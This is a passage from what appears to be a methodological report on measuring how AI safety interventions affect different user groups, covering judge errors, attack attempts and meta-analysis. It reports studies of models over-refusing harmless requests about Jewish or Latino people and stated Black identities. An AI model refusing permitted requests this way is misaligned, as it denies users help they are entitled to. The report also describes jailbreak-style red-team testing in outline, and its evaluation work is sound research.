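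For the second trial, Grüning and Katsaros analysed seven overlapping groups separately, using 40,000 of the users. They found no change in how much any group visited, read or posted. This is weaker evidence, because separate tests do not compare the groups with one another and the groups were much smaller than the whole trial. Only 2,689 of the 40,000 had posted anything in the previous month, and these are the people most likely to change what they write. Grüning and Katsaros estimate that the full trial could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In a group of 2,689, the smallest detectable effect would be about six times larger.

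The trials make it unlikely that such a filter affects light and heavy users very differently. They do not show whether its effects differ by age, ethnicity or language. The second trial could hardly have tested for differences by language, because the classifier scored only text from members who used the site in English. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers kept control of the analysis and the decision to publish.

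### What users reveal about themselves

Kempermann found that safety ratings for highly vulnerable users fell by two points out of seven when the judge, OpenAI's language model o3, was given their circumstances. The model scored every answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a specific fictional person. People with professional experience in health care or finance invented these fictional users, and the researchers kept three at each of three levels of vulnerability for every topic.

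For people of medium vulnerability, the rating of health advice fell by about one point and the rating of financial advice hardly changed. For people of low vulnerability, the ratings stayed the same or rose slightly. The pattern appeared in all three models that gave the advice: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These scores measure levels of safety, not the effect of a safety intervention, because the study did not compare results with and without one. A judge told that someone is ill and in debt may also lower its score too readily, and no human experts checked the ratings. Even if the gap is real, an intervention might protect vulnerable users just as well as it protects others.

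In a second experiment, Kempermann and the other researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. Ratings of the new answers rose from 3 to nearly 4 for highly vulnerable users and changed little for everyone else. The experiment changed the user's message rather than the system, but a developer could turn it into a safety intervention by having the system ask for such facts before giving advice. The results suggest that the most vulnerable users would gain the most from this but would still receive less safe advice than others. Adding the facts that professionals considered most important worked no better than adding the ones that users said they would mention, perhaps because the two lists were so similar. For health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of the top five facts.

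Afrasyab's results also suggest that the effect of a safety intervention can depend on how much the user reveals, since the medical instruction helped far more when the question lacked clinical detail.

#### Stated identity and dialect

Users who reveal more about themselves can also get worse answers. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 unfinished Wikipedia sentences that touched on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user first said he was a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the request in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

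Qwen never refused, so the results on refusal come from Gemma alone. With other factors held constant, Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. These prompts differed by only one word, so the comparison of stated identities is fair. Testing a harmless edit like the one Yang and colleagues used would show how much any small change affects refusal.

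Haq and Saldías also describe a large effect of dialect, but their dialect prompts left out the user's statement of identity. They mainly count "soft refusals", replies that avoid the task without citing a policy. There were 630 when the user stated in standard English that he was Black, and 116 when he wrote in African American Vernacular English. With standard English and no stated identity, there were 95, slightly fewer than with the dialect, so most of the drop from 630 comes from leaving out the identity. The White and Singaporean identities averaged 424 soft refusals each, so stating any identity seems to raise the number sharply. Singaporean English did appear to reduce soft refusals, to 16.

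Much of this may not concern safety. Of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals, 98% were soft, and the keywords used to find them included "provide the full prompt" and "I don't understand". Someone who receives half a sentence might well ask for the rest, especially if the message begins with an introduction and a request for help. Haq and Saldías rightly argue that such replies still burden the user, but the replies may be unrelated to any safety intervention.

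The dialect was synthetic and appeared only in the instruction before each sentence. The results show how two models react to a few markers of dialect, and native speakers' real requests might produce different results. The study also did not compare models with and without safety training, so it cannot show that the training caused the gaps. A developer with access to earlier versions of a model could test this by running the same prompts before and after its safety training.

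### The group that a prompt is about

A safety intervention may also treat requests differently depending on whom they mention. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on four sets of English prompts. The largest set, ToxiGen, has around 251,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups, roughly half of them hateful. Two language models classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

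Refusal rates are hard to compare between groups if a larger share of one group's prompts are hateful. Suppose a model refuses 30% of hateful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about group A and 40% of the prompts about group B are hateful, the model refuses 20% of all prompts about A and 15% of all prompts about B. The model treats the groups identically, so the 5-point gap comes only from the different mix of prompts in the test set.

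Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mixture of prompts:

adjusted refusal rate(g) = Σ P(refusal | g, t) × P(t)

t is the type of prompt, hateful or harmless, and P(t) is its share of the whole test set. With half the prompts of each type, both groups in the example have an adjusted rate of 17.5%. The difference between a group's raw and adjusted rates is the distortion caused by its mixture of prompts. In the paper's breakdown of ToxiGen by group, the difference is small, at most 1.16 points, because the set is nearly balanced.

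A positive difference under the formula means only that the group has a larger share of the kind of prompt that the model refuses more often, although the paper's appendix describes it as over-protection of the group. The adjusted rates are the right figures for judging how a model treats a group, but they correct only for the split between hateful and harmless prompts. A group could still look different because its hateful prompts are more extreme.

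#### Refusing harmless requests

The evidence of selective over-refusal is fairly good. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.99. These refusals can also affect users who belong to the group mentioned. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish.

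The size of the problem depends on the prompts and the model. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5% of prompts in BOLD, the collection of harmless Wikipedia sentences that Haq and Saldías also used. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 3.3% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts, less than half as many as Llama. A tester should therefore name the groups that the product's users write about and include harmless requests about each one.

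#### Answering hateful requests

Al Hasan and Biswas's figures give little support to their further conclusion that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata, a small model developed for India, gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities and to between 2.6% and 5.7% of those about other groups. No other model has such a gap. Of the 13 groups, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers least often to prompts about people with mental disabilities (0.05%) and most often to prompts about Jewish people (0.59%).

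Most of these differences are also smaller than the disagreement between judges. One judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe for 0.11% of hateful prompts and the other for 1.12%, and their rates had a correlation of only 0.36 across models. If a judge makes more mistakes about some groups than others, those mistakes alone can create a gap. Disability is still worth naming because an evaluation would take few resources and the result for Airavata is large, but these results don't establish that models in general have this weakness.

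Al Hasan and Biswas tested each model once, as released, so all of these results are levels rather than changes. The differences between Llama and Qwen may reflect their safety training, their other training or the text they were trained on. To isolate the effect of an intervention, a tester would need to compare the same model with and without it.

### Which groups to name

For most products, testers should group users by language first, because language is easy to record and is the only grouping in which the intervention's effect has been reported to change sign. They should also group users by circumstances wherever a system gives personal advice, and measure over-refusal for any group that users often mention. None of these evaluations compared users by age, and Haq and Saldías used the same gender (male) and the same job for every user who stated an identity. Groups missing from these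 evaluations may therefore still matter, and a product for teenagers would need an evaluation by age whatever the published evidence shows.

The table rates the evidence that each characteristic matters. "Effect" means a study compared results with and without an intervention, and "level" means it only compared safety between groups.

| Candidate groups | Main finding | Effect or level | Strength of evidence |
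|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the conversation | Fukui: safety instruction helped in English; harm in Japanese in one of three models | Effect | Moderate that the effect varies; weak that it harms Japanese speakers |
| Detail given in a medical question | Afrasyab: instruction helped more when detail was missing | Effect | Moderate; the two kinds of question came from different collections |
| Past activity on a platform | Grüning and Katsaros: no clear differences in two large trials | Effect | Good against large differences; weak for small groups |
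| Circumstances the user does not mention | Kempermann: answers rated less safe for highly vulnerable users | Level | Moderate for a gap in safety; no expert check of the judge |
| Identity the user states | Haq and Saldías: more refusals for a stated Black identity than a White one | Level | Weak; one model, and most refusals were soft |
| Dialect | Haq and Saldías: little change in refusals for African American Vernacular English, fewer for Singaporean English | Level | Weak; one model and synthetic dialect |
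| Group mentioned in a harmless request | Al Hasan and Biswas: more refusals for some ethnic and religious groups | Level | Moderate; judges agreed, but rates varied by model and prompt set |
| Group attacked in a hateful request | Al Hasan and Biswas: a marked disability gap in one model | Level | Weak; judges disagreed |

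## Checking that the evaluations measured the same thing

After choosing the groups, an analyst collects every evaluation that tested the intervention on them. Two testers may both report that a filter lowered the attack success rate by 10 points but define "success" and "rate" differently. If they also tested different groups, the analyst can mistake a difference in method for a difference between users.

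### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity behind an attack success rate through three choices. The success criteria, s, state which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution, D, states which harmful requests the test is about and how common each one is. The conditions, C, cover everything else, such as the model's settings and the number of tries an attacker gets. With one try per goal, the quantity is

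α = P[s(R; P) = 1]

where P is a request drawn from D and R is the system's response to it under C. Nobody observes α directly. The tester uses a finite set of prompts in place of D and a judge in place of s, and the attack success rate is the resulting estimate.

Two rates are therefore comparable only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate is a sound estimate of its own quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients would not fix that.

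A tester who runs both arms with the same procedure usually keeps the criteria, goals and conditions fixed within the evaluation. They are much more likely to vary from one tester to the next, so an analyst should check at least these items:

| Item | What to compare | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Exact version, and which other safeguards stayed on | One tester evaluates a filter alone, another the filter plus a safety instruction |
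| Base model | Model, version and settings | Fukui's safety instruction appeared to harm Japanese speakers in one model out of three |
| Attempts | Responses per prompt, and the rule for combining them | One tester takes a single response, another counts a success in any of ten |
| Success criteria | Written definition of a harmful response | One tester counts any answer to a listed prompt, another only answers that give usable help |
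| Judge | Identity, instructions, and error rates in each group and arm | One judge reads Yoruba well, another reads it poorly |
| Group labels | Definition of each group, and how the tester assigned people or prompts to it | "Young users" means under 18 in one evaluation and under 25 in another |

Prompt sets nearly always differ as well, and they need an adjustment of their own when the analyst applies the result to real users.

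Published papers often leave out some of these details. Chouldechova and colleagues found many definitions of the attack success rate ambiguous, with the calculation missing from the published code. Naming a prompt collection is also not enough to identify the prompts used. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes papers that used as few as 40 prompts from a larger collection, often with little or no record of how the researchers picked them.

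Minor settings can matter too. Beyer and colleagues repeated one attack on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, while varying details such as the formatting around the prompt and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing text that precedes a conversation. An error that shifts the rates with and without the filter equally cancels out when a tester measures both in the same set-up, but it may not when an analyst takes the two rates from different papers.

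#### Success criteria and group labels

Some prompts in "harmful" collections are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had listed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A filter that correctly lets the two allowed prompts through would get a lower score for it.

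This can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a filter cuts the rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts from 40% to 20% in two groups. All of group A's prompts are harmful, but half of group B's are harmless questions that the system always answers and the tester always counts as harmful answers. The measured rate in group B falls from 70% to 60%, so the filter seems to help group B half as much as group A. Beyer and colleagues also mention questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions, which are a problem when the groups are users in different countries.

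Group labels can hide similar differences. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested prompts written in Hong Kong Cantonese, but the annotators assessed the answers by the laws and customs relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid tests under Canadian law. Another tester's "Cantonese" results could easily refer to users with different legal rights.

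Wrong labels usually make an interaction look smaller. The earlier filter changes harmful answers by −10 points in group A and +4 in group B. If a fifth of the people labelled A belong to B, and a fifth of those labelled B belong to A, the measured effects are −7.2 points in A and +1.2 in B, so most of the harm to group B is missing from the results.

### The number of attempts

A prompt that doesn't produce a harmful response on one try may produce one on a later try. If each attempt independently has a chance p of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows an intervention that halves p in two groups.

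| Attempts per prompt | High-risk group (10% to 5% per attempt) | Change in points | Low-risk group (1% to 0.5% per attempt) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% to 5.0% | −5.0 | 1.0% to 0.5% | −0.5 |
| 10 | 65.1% to 40.1% | −25.0 | 9.6% to 4.9% | −4.7 |
| 50 | 99.5% to 92.3% | −7.2 | 39.5% to 22.2% | −17.3 |

In the high-risk group, the measured effect grows to about 26 points at 13 attempts and then shrinks, because with enough attempts nearly every prompt succeeds in both arms. An analyst who compared one tester's one-attempt result in English with another's ten-attempt result in Spanish could find a 20-point interaction where none exists. Even when both groups get the same number of attempts, which group appears to benefit more depends on that number, with the high-risk group ahead at one or ten attempts and the low-risk group ahead at fifty.

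All of these numbers are valid. A single attempt is closer to what happens when someone asks a risky question once, while fifty attempts are closer to what a determined attacker would do. An analyst should choose the number of attempts that suits the decision and use it for every group.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attack methods that didn't measure the same thing for each. The study used one response per goal for the first method and the most promising of 392 for the second, and reported success rates of 31% and 89%. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, a set of 392 would include at least one success 98% of the time. We therefore can't conclude from these rates that the second method is better, though it may be.

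#### When more attempts reverse the sign

The number of attempts per prompt can change the direction of an effect averaged over prompts, even though it cannot do so for a single prompt, where a lower chance of a harmful answer per attempt always means a lower chance over K attempts. Suppose that without a filter, 20% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, while with the filter every prompt has a 10% chance of producing one on each attempt. With one attempt per prompt, the filter lowers the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer from 20% to 10%. With ten attempts, it raises that share from 20% to 65%.

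Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an experiment with two Llama 2 models and 100 prompts. Making the models' word choices more random left the one-attempt success rate at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because the extra randomness gave a small chance of success to prompts that had almost none before.

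This makes it risky to convert a published rate from one number of attempts to another. If every prompt had the same chance, a ten-attempt rate A would imply a one-attempt rate of 1 − (1 − A)^(1/10). For the unfiltered system in the example above, this formula gives 2.2%, but the true rate is 20%.

Records of each attempt solve most of the problem. If a prompt produced c harmful responses in n attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one harmful response is

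1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An analyst can average this over prompts to reduce a fifty-attempt evaluation to one attempt or ten. The reverse is impossible without strong assumptions, so the evaluation with the fewest attempts sets the limit.

### Judge errors that are equal in both arms

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it labels harmful. If the true rate of harmful responses is r, the expected measured rate is

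m = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

When the judge has the same two error rates in both arms, subtracting one arm from the other gives

measured effect = (TPR − FPR) × true effect

The judge's errors therefore shrink the measured effect. Suppose an intervention lowers the rate of harmful answers by 10 percentage points in both English and Yoruba. In English the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, so the measured effect is −8.5 points. In Yoruba the rates are 0.60 and 0.20, so the measured effect is −4 points. The judge's lower accuracy in Yoruba makes the intervention look about half as effective there as in English, although the true effect is the same.

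Equal errors can't reverse the direction of an effect as long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than acceptable ones. They can still make an intervention appear to fail a group it protects.

The problem can occur even when a judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful responses half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harm in one system and raises more false alarms in the other. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In results they cite from another study, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge put it at 64% and 36%.

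Repeated attempts at a prompt make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses, and its mistakes are independent, a system that never gives a harmful answer will appear to give one on 40% of prompts with ten attempts each and on 92% with fifty.

A judge's verdict may also depend on what the judge read just before. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three language models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding show that shuffling the order and averaging the verdicts can give a biased estimate of the difference in quality between two groups, and that collecting more verdicts does not remove the bias. They recommend a statistical model that includes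 the effects of order and batch. Testers can also avoid order effects by giving the judge one response at a time.

### When the intervention changes the judge's errors

Many safety interventions change the style of answers as well as their content. A model may add warnings or replace a blunt refusal with a gentle redirection, and the judge may find the new style harder to score. With subscript 1 for the arm with the intervention and 0 for the arm without it, the measured effect becomes

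(TPR₀ − FPR₀) × (r₁ − r₀) + (TPR₁ − TPR₀) × r₁ + (FPR₁ − FPR₀) × (1 − r₁)

The first term is the shrunken effect from before. The other two come entirely from the change in the judge's errors, and they remain even if the intervention does nothing.

Suppose an intervention only adds a warning to the start of each answer, and 30% of answers are harmful in both arms. If the warnings cause the judge to miss more harmful answers, lowering its TPR from 0.90 to 0.60, the measured effect is −9 points. If the intervention also raised the rate of harmful answers in a group from 30% to 35%, the measured rate would still fall by about 6 points, so the intervention would appear to protect a group it harmed.

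The error can also make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose an intervention lowers the true rate from 30% to 20% by teaching the model to redirect users politely, and the judge's FPR rises from 0.05 to 0.15 because it mistakes some redirections for compliance. The evaluation then measures the 10-point improvement as half a point.

Uneven judge errors distort small effects most easily. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a change that raises the share of good answers by 2.0 percentage points, to 65%. If the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version, it reports a fall of 0.25 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have studied this problem, which they call differential misclassification, since the 1950s. The bias depends on how much the judge's errors differ between the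 two versions, so a judge with high overall accuracy can still get the comparison wrong.

This may explain why Afrasyab's judges disagreed about whether the medical safety instruction helped Gemini 3.5 Flash. If each judge had made errors at the same rate in both arms, they would have agreed on the direction of the effect, apart from chance. At least one may therefore have treated the two styles of answer differently.

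### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people label a sample of the responses, an analyst can estimate the judge's error rates and reverse the formula for m:

r = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops this correction and gives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the test. In the Yoruba example, suppose the true rates are 30% without the intervention and 20% with it. The judge's measured rates would be 32% and 28%, and the formula recovers the true rates from them.

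The sample must cover each group in each arm. If an analyst combined the English and Yoruba labels in equal numbers, the average TPR would be 0.75 and the average FPR 0.125. Dividing both measured effects by the difference, 0.625, would give −13.6 points for English and −6.4 for Yoruba, widening the false gap from 4.5 points to 7.2.

Error rates from an earlier study are no substitute. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one AI agent cannot in general be applied to another, because they can depend on what the judge reads. It recommends correcting a result only where the labelled sample covers the target and the judge is informative, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values. For example, if an analyst knew only that TPR − FPR was the same in both arms and lay between 0.40 and 0.85, a measured effect of −4 points would imply a true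 effect between −10 and −4.7 points.

#### How many labels

Dividing by a small number magnifies chance errors. Suppose each arm has 1,000 responses to separate prompts, people label a random 200 of them, and the true rates are again 30% and 20%. The approximate standard errors of the estimated effect, in percentage points, are:

| Method | Accurate judge (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05) | Weak judge (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.20) |
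|---|---|---|
| Divide by TPR − FPR | 3.7 | 11.8 |
| Use the human labels alone | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Combine human labels with the judge's counts | 2.9 | 4.0 |

With the weak judge, the division method is much worse than ignoring the judge. The third method multiplies the share of responses that the judge flagged by the fraction of flagged responses that people found harmful. It then does the same for the unflagged responses and adds the two results. This works only if the labelled responses are a random sample from the same group and arm, but if they are, a poor judge adds little error to the estimate.

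Prediction-powered inference follows the same principle. It is a family of methods for combining a few reliable labels with many unreliable ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) used it to correct statistical tests, including in simulations where the judge favoured one group. On real judge data, the corrected tests kept their false alarm rate at the intended level.

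The table also shows that a weak judge adds little. With only 200 labels per arm, even the best method gives a 95% interval of about ±8 points for the group where the judge is weak. A tester who wants to know whether an intervention fails Yoruba speakers may have to pay for more Yoruba labels, because more automatically scored prompts would hardly narrow the interval.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, shows that labelling on this scale is feasible. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses, a 5% sample balanced across languages, types of harm and models. Their agreement with the judge, GPT-4o, had an average kappa of 0.63 across languages, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms, so an analyst would need the underlying counts to correct a result. An evaluation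 of an intervention would also need a sample balanced across its two arms.

Human labels can also contain errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises testers to have people evaluate some of the data in every language, document the annotators' language skills and expertise, and allow for disagreement between them. If the Yoruba annotators are stricter than the English ones, using their labels to correct the judge will carry that difference into the comparison. Having several people label the same responses, including some translated into the other language, would help reveal it.

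### Joint testing exercises

Testers can prevent many mismatches by planning their evaluations together. Government AI safety institutes from several countries have done this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduced an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom to examine whether test results change with language.

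Vij and colleagues report an exercise in which the institutes translated a common set of English prompts into nine other languages, though some languages received only part of the set. Singapore's institute ran two models on all the prompts and used a third model as the judge. Annotators from the participating institutes then labelled the responses in their own languages, using a shared guide. This design holds the models, settings, number of attempts and judge constant, which is rare across separate evaluations.

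The judge's verdict differed from the human one for 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It differed for at most 5% in each of the other four languages, which include English and Kiswahili. The judge can therefore be inaccurate even in a language with plenty of training text. These figures may also reflect differences between annotators, since each language had its own small team and there was little cross-checking.

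The most common reason for disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted such answers, so an intervention that taught a model to add warnings could receive undeserved credit, and the error could be larger in some languages than others. Vij and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their main safety results on the human labels. Had they relied on the judge, the models would have looked 18.9 points safer in Japanese than they were if every disagreement had been a missed harmful answer. Equal numbers of missed harmful answers and false alarms would have cancelled out, leaving the overall rate correct.

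#### Testing agents

The network's third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, with two agents and two judges. One judge disagreed with the human annotators 15% to 36% of the time, depending on the language, and the other 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

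After feedback from the previous exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. If the verdicts influenced the earlier annotators, the disagreement rates in the multilingual exercise are too low.

The exercise also shows how success criteria can mix different outcomes. In some scenarios, an agent could fail by doing something harmful, refusing a harmless task or being unable to operate the tools. The two agents' average pass rates, about 46% and 23%, combine safety, over-refusal and competence. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. An intervention that made agents better at using tools could raise the pass rate without making them any safer.

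A separate part of the exercise measured skill at cybersecurity tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) says that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests. The teams agreed on a common set-up with ten attempts per task, then varied one setting at a time. On one collection of 79 tasks, the two models solved 49% and 57% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, so the number of attempts would strongly affect the result. Other differences mattered less. For example, one model often reached its text limit on a harder collection, but doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate. By varying one setting at a time, testers can learn which differences between evaluations an analyst may safely ignore.

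#### OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) states that it was not aiming for exact comparisons. Both companies relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards, so the results do not describe the products people used. The companies' tests also differed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic describing its tests as simulated high-stakes situations, often with long conversations.

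One of OpenAI's tests used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and an automatic grader scored the answers. The main score was an average over the 10% of attempts that the grader rated most harmful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grader errors accounted for most of this gap. The grader tended to mark indirect refusals as harmful, and the Claude models gave more of them. A score based on the worst-graded attempts is especially sensitive to such errors because it selects false alarms along with real failures.

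OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were still clearly easier to manipulate after the researchers used the manual review to allow for grader errors. But OpenAI did not publish error rates for each model, so readers cannot correct the scores themselves.

These exercises compared models or languages, and none measured the effect of a safety intervention. The multilingual design would need only one more arm to do so. The institutes could send the same translated prompts to each model with and without the intervention. They could then ask annotators to label a random sample of responses from every language and arm, without telling them which arm each response came from.

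## Combining published tables: compare groups inside each evaluation first

Suppose several evaluations of the same filter define harm in the same way, use equally good judges and report the effect for each user group. It is safer to compare the groups within each evaluation and then pool those comparisons than to pool each group's results and compare the totals. Comparing the totals can give a badly wrong answer, because the evaluations that tested one group may differ from those that tested another in ways that have nothing to do with the users.

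### An example with three evaluations

In this invented example, testers A, B and C evaluate a filter on English prompts (group E) and on prompts in a less common language (group L). Effects are in percentage points, and a negative number means fewer harmful answers.

| Evaluation | Effect in group E | Prompts per arm, group E | Effect in group L | Prompts per arm, group L | L minus E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
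| A | −20 | 800 | −8 | 200 | +12 |
| B | −6 | 800 | +6 | 200 | +12 |
| C | Not tested | 0 | −16 | 1,600 | Unknown |

The filter worked 12 points less well for group L in both evaluations that tested both groups. (Whether the +6 in evaluation B proves harm is a separate question.) Evaluation C tested only group L and found a large benefit. Perhaps tester C used attacks that the filter blocks easily, or a base model that gave more harmful answers without the filter.

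For simplicity, assume that the two arms use separate prompts and that about 30% of answers are harmful. Each answer then has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The effect is the difference between the two arms, so their variances add, and with n prompts per arm its standard error is 100 × √(0.42/n) percentage points. That is 2.3 points for 800 prompts, 4.6 for 200 and 1.6 for 1,600.

### Three ways to compare the groups

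*Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments* (Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) describes three procedures that medical researchers use for this comparison and calls them "daft", "deluded" and "deft".

#### Relating the overall effect to the group mix

The "daft" procedure ignores the separate results for each group. It takes the overall effect in each evaluation, d_j, and relates it to p_j, the share of that evaluation's prompts that came from group L:

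d_j = α + β p_j

Statisticians call this a meta-regression. The slope β estimates the interaction because it equals the predicted effect when every prompt comes from group L minus the predicted effect when none does.

Group L supplied 20% of the prompts in both A and B, and all of them in C. The overall effects are −17.6 points in A, −3.6 in B and −16 in C. A and B average −10.6, so the slope is (−16 + 10.6)/0.8 = −6.75 points, with a 95% interval from −12.1 to −1.4. The regression suggests that the filter protects group L better than group E. This statistically significant result is the opposite of what A and B found.

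#### Pooling each group separately

The "deluded" procedure pools the results for each group and subtracts one total from the other:

difference = Σ w_Lj d_Lj − Σ w_Ej d_Ej

Here d_Lj and d_Ej are the effects in evaluation j, and each group has its own set of weights, which add up to 1. With fixed-effect weights, which in this example are proportional to the number of prompts, the totals are:

- Group E: (800 × −20 + 800 × −6) / 1,600 = −13 points
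- Group L: (200 × −8 + 200 × 6 + 1,600 × −16) / 2,000 = −13 points

The difference is zero, plus or minus 4.3 points, so the filter seems to protect both groups equally well.

#### Comparing the groups within each evaluation

The "deft" procedure starts by calculating the interaction within each evaluation, g_j = d_Lj − d_Ej. Its variance is the sum of the two groups' variances, v_Lj + v_Ej. The analyst then pools the interactions as in any other meta-analysis:

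g = Σ w_j g_j / Σ w_j, where w_j = 1/(v_Lj + v_Ej)

Evaluations A and B each give an interaction of +12 points with a standard error of 5.1, so the pooled interaction is +12, plus or minus 7.1. Evaluation C contributes nothing because it contains no comparison between the groups.

| Procedure | Estimated interaction (L minus E) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relate overall effects to the group mix | −6.75 | −12.1 to −1.4 |
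| Pool each group, fixed-effect model | 0 | −4.3 to 4.3 |
| Pool each group, random-effects model | +6.5 | −12.5 to 25.6 |
| Compare groups within each evaluation | +12 | 4.9 to 19.1 |

A misleading estimate has the narrowest interval, so an analyst who preferred the most precise estimate would conclude that the two groups benefit equally.

Switching to a random-effects model helps only partly. It gives evaluation C less weight in group L, which moves the estimate about halfway to +12, but the interval becomes very wide because the model treats the 14-point gap between A and B as uncertainty about each group. Comparing the groups within each evaluation avoids this problem because the gap is the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes it.

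#### What the published tables must contain

To compare groups within an evaluation, an analyst needs each group's effect and its standard error. If a table gives a 95% interval instead, the standard error is the interval's width divided by 3.92. If it gives only each arm's rate r and number of prompts n, the variance of the difference in rates is the sum of r(1 − r)/n over the two arms. That formula usually overstates the variance when the same prompts went to both arms. If results for each group are missing, Fisher and colleagues advise asking the researchers for them.

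Adding the two groups' variances assumes that their results are independent. This is reasonable in medicine, where the groups contain different patients. In AI evaluations, group L's prompts may be translations of group E's, and an attack that gets past the filter in one language will often get past it in the other. The interaction estimate is then more precise than the formula implies, but an analyst needs the individual records to calculate by how much.

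With more than two groups, the analyst can choose one as a reference and compare each of the others with it. For a characteristic such as age, Fisher and colleagues recommend against splitting people into "young" and "old", because this wastes information and the choice of cut-off can change the result. The analyst can instead estimate how much the effect changes per year of age within each evaluation, then pool those slopes.

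### Where the error comes from

Suppose the true interaction, γ, is the same in every evaluation, and let θ_j be the effect on group E in evaluation j. The effect on group L is then θ_j + γ. Putting these into the formula for pooling each group gives

difference = γ + Σ (w_Lj − w_Ej) θ_j

The second term is the aggregation bias. In the example, an interaction of +12 implies that the filter would have reduced harmful answers to English prompts by 28 points in evaluation C, had anyone tested them. The weights for evaluations A, B and C are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in group L, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in group E. The bias is therefore

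(−0.4 × −20) + (−0.4 × −6) + (0.8 × −28) = −12

which exactly cancels the true interaction.

This bias arises only if the evaluations have different weights in the two groups and the filter tends to work better, or worse, in the evaluations where one group has more weight. If the filter had the same effect on English prompts in every evaluation, unequal weights would not cause bias.

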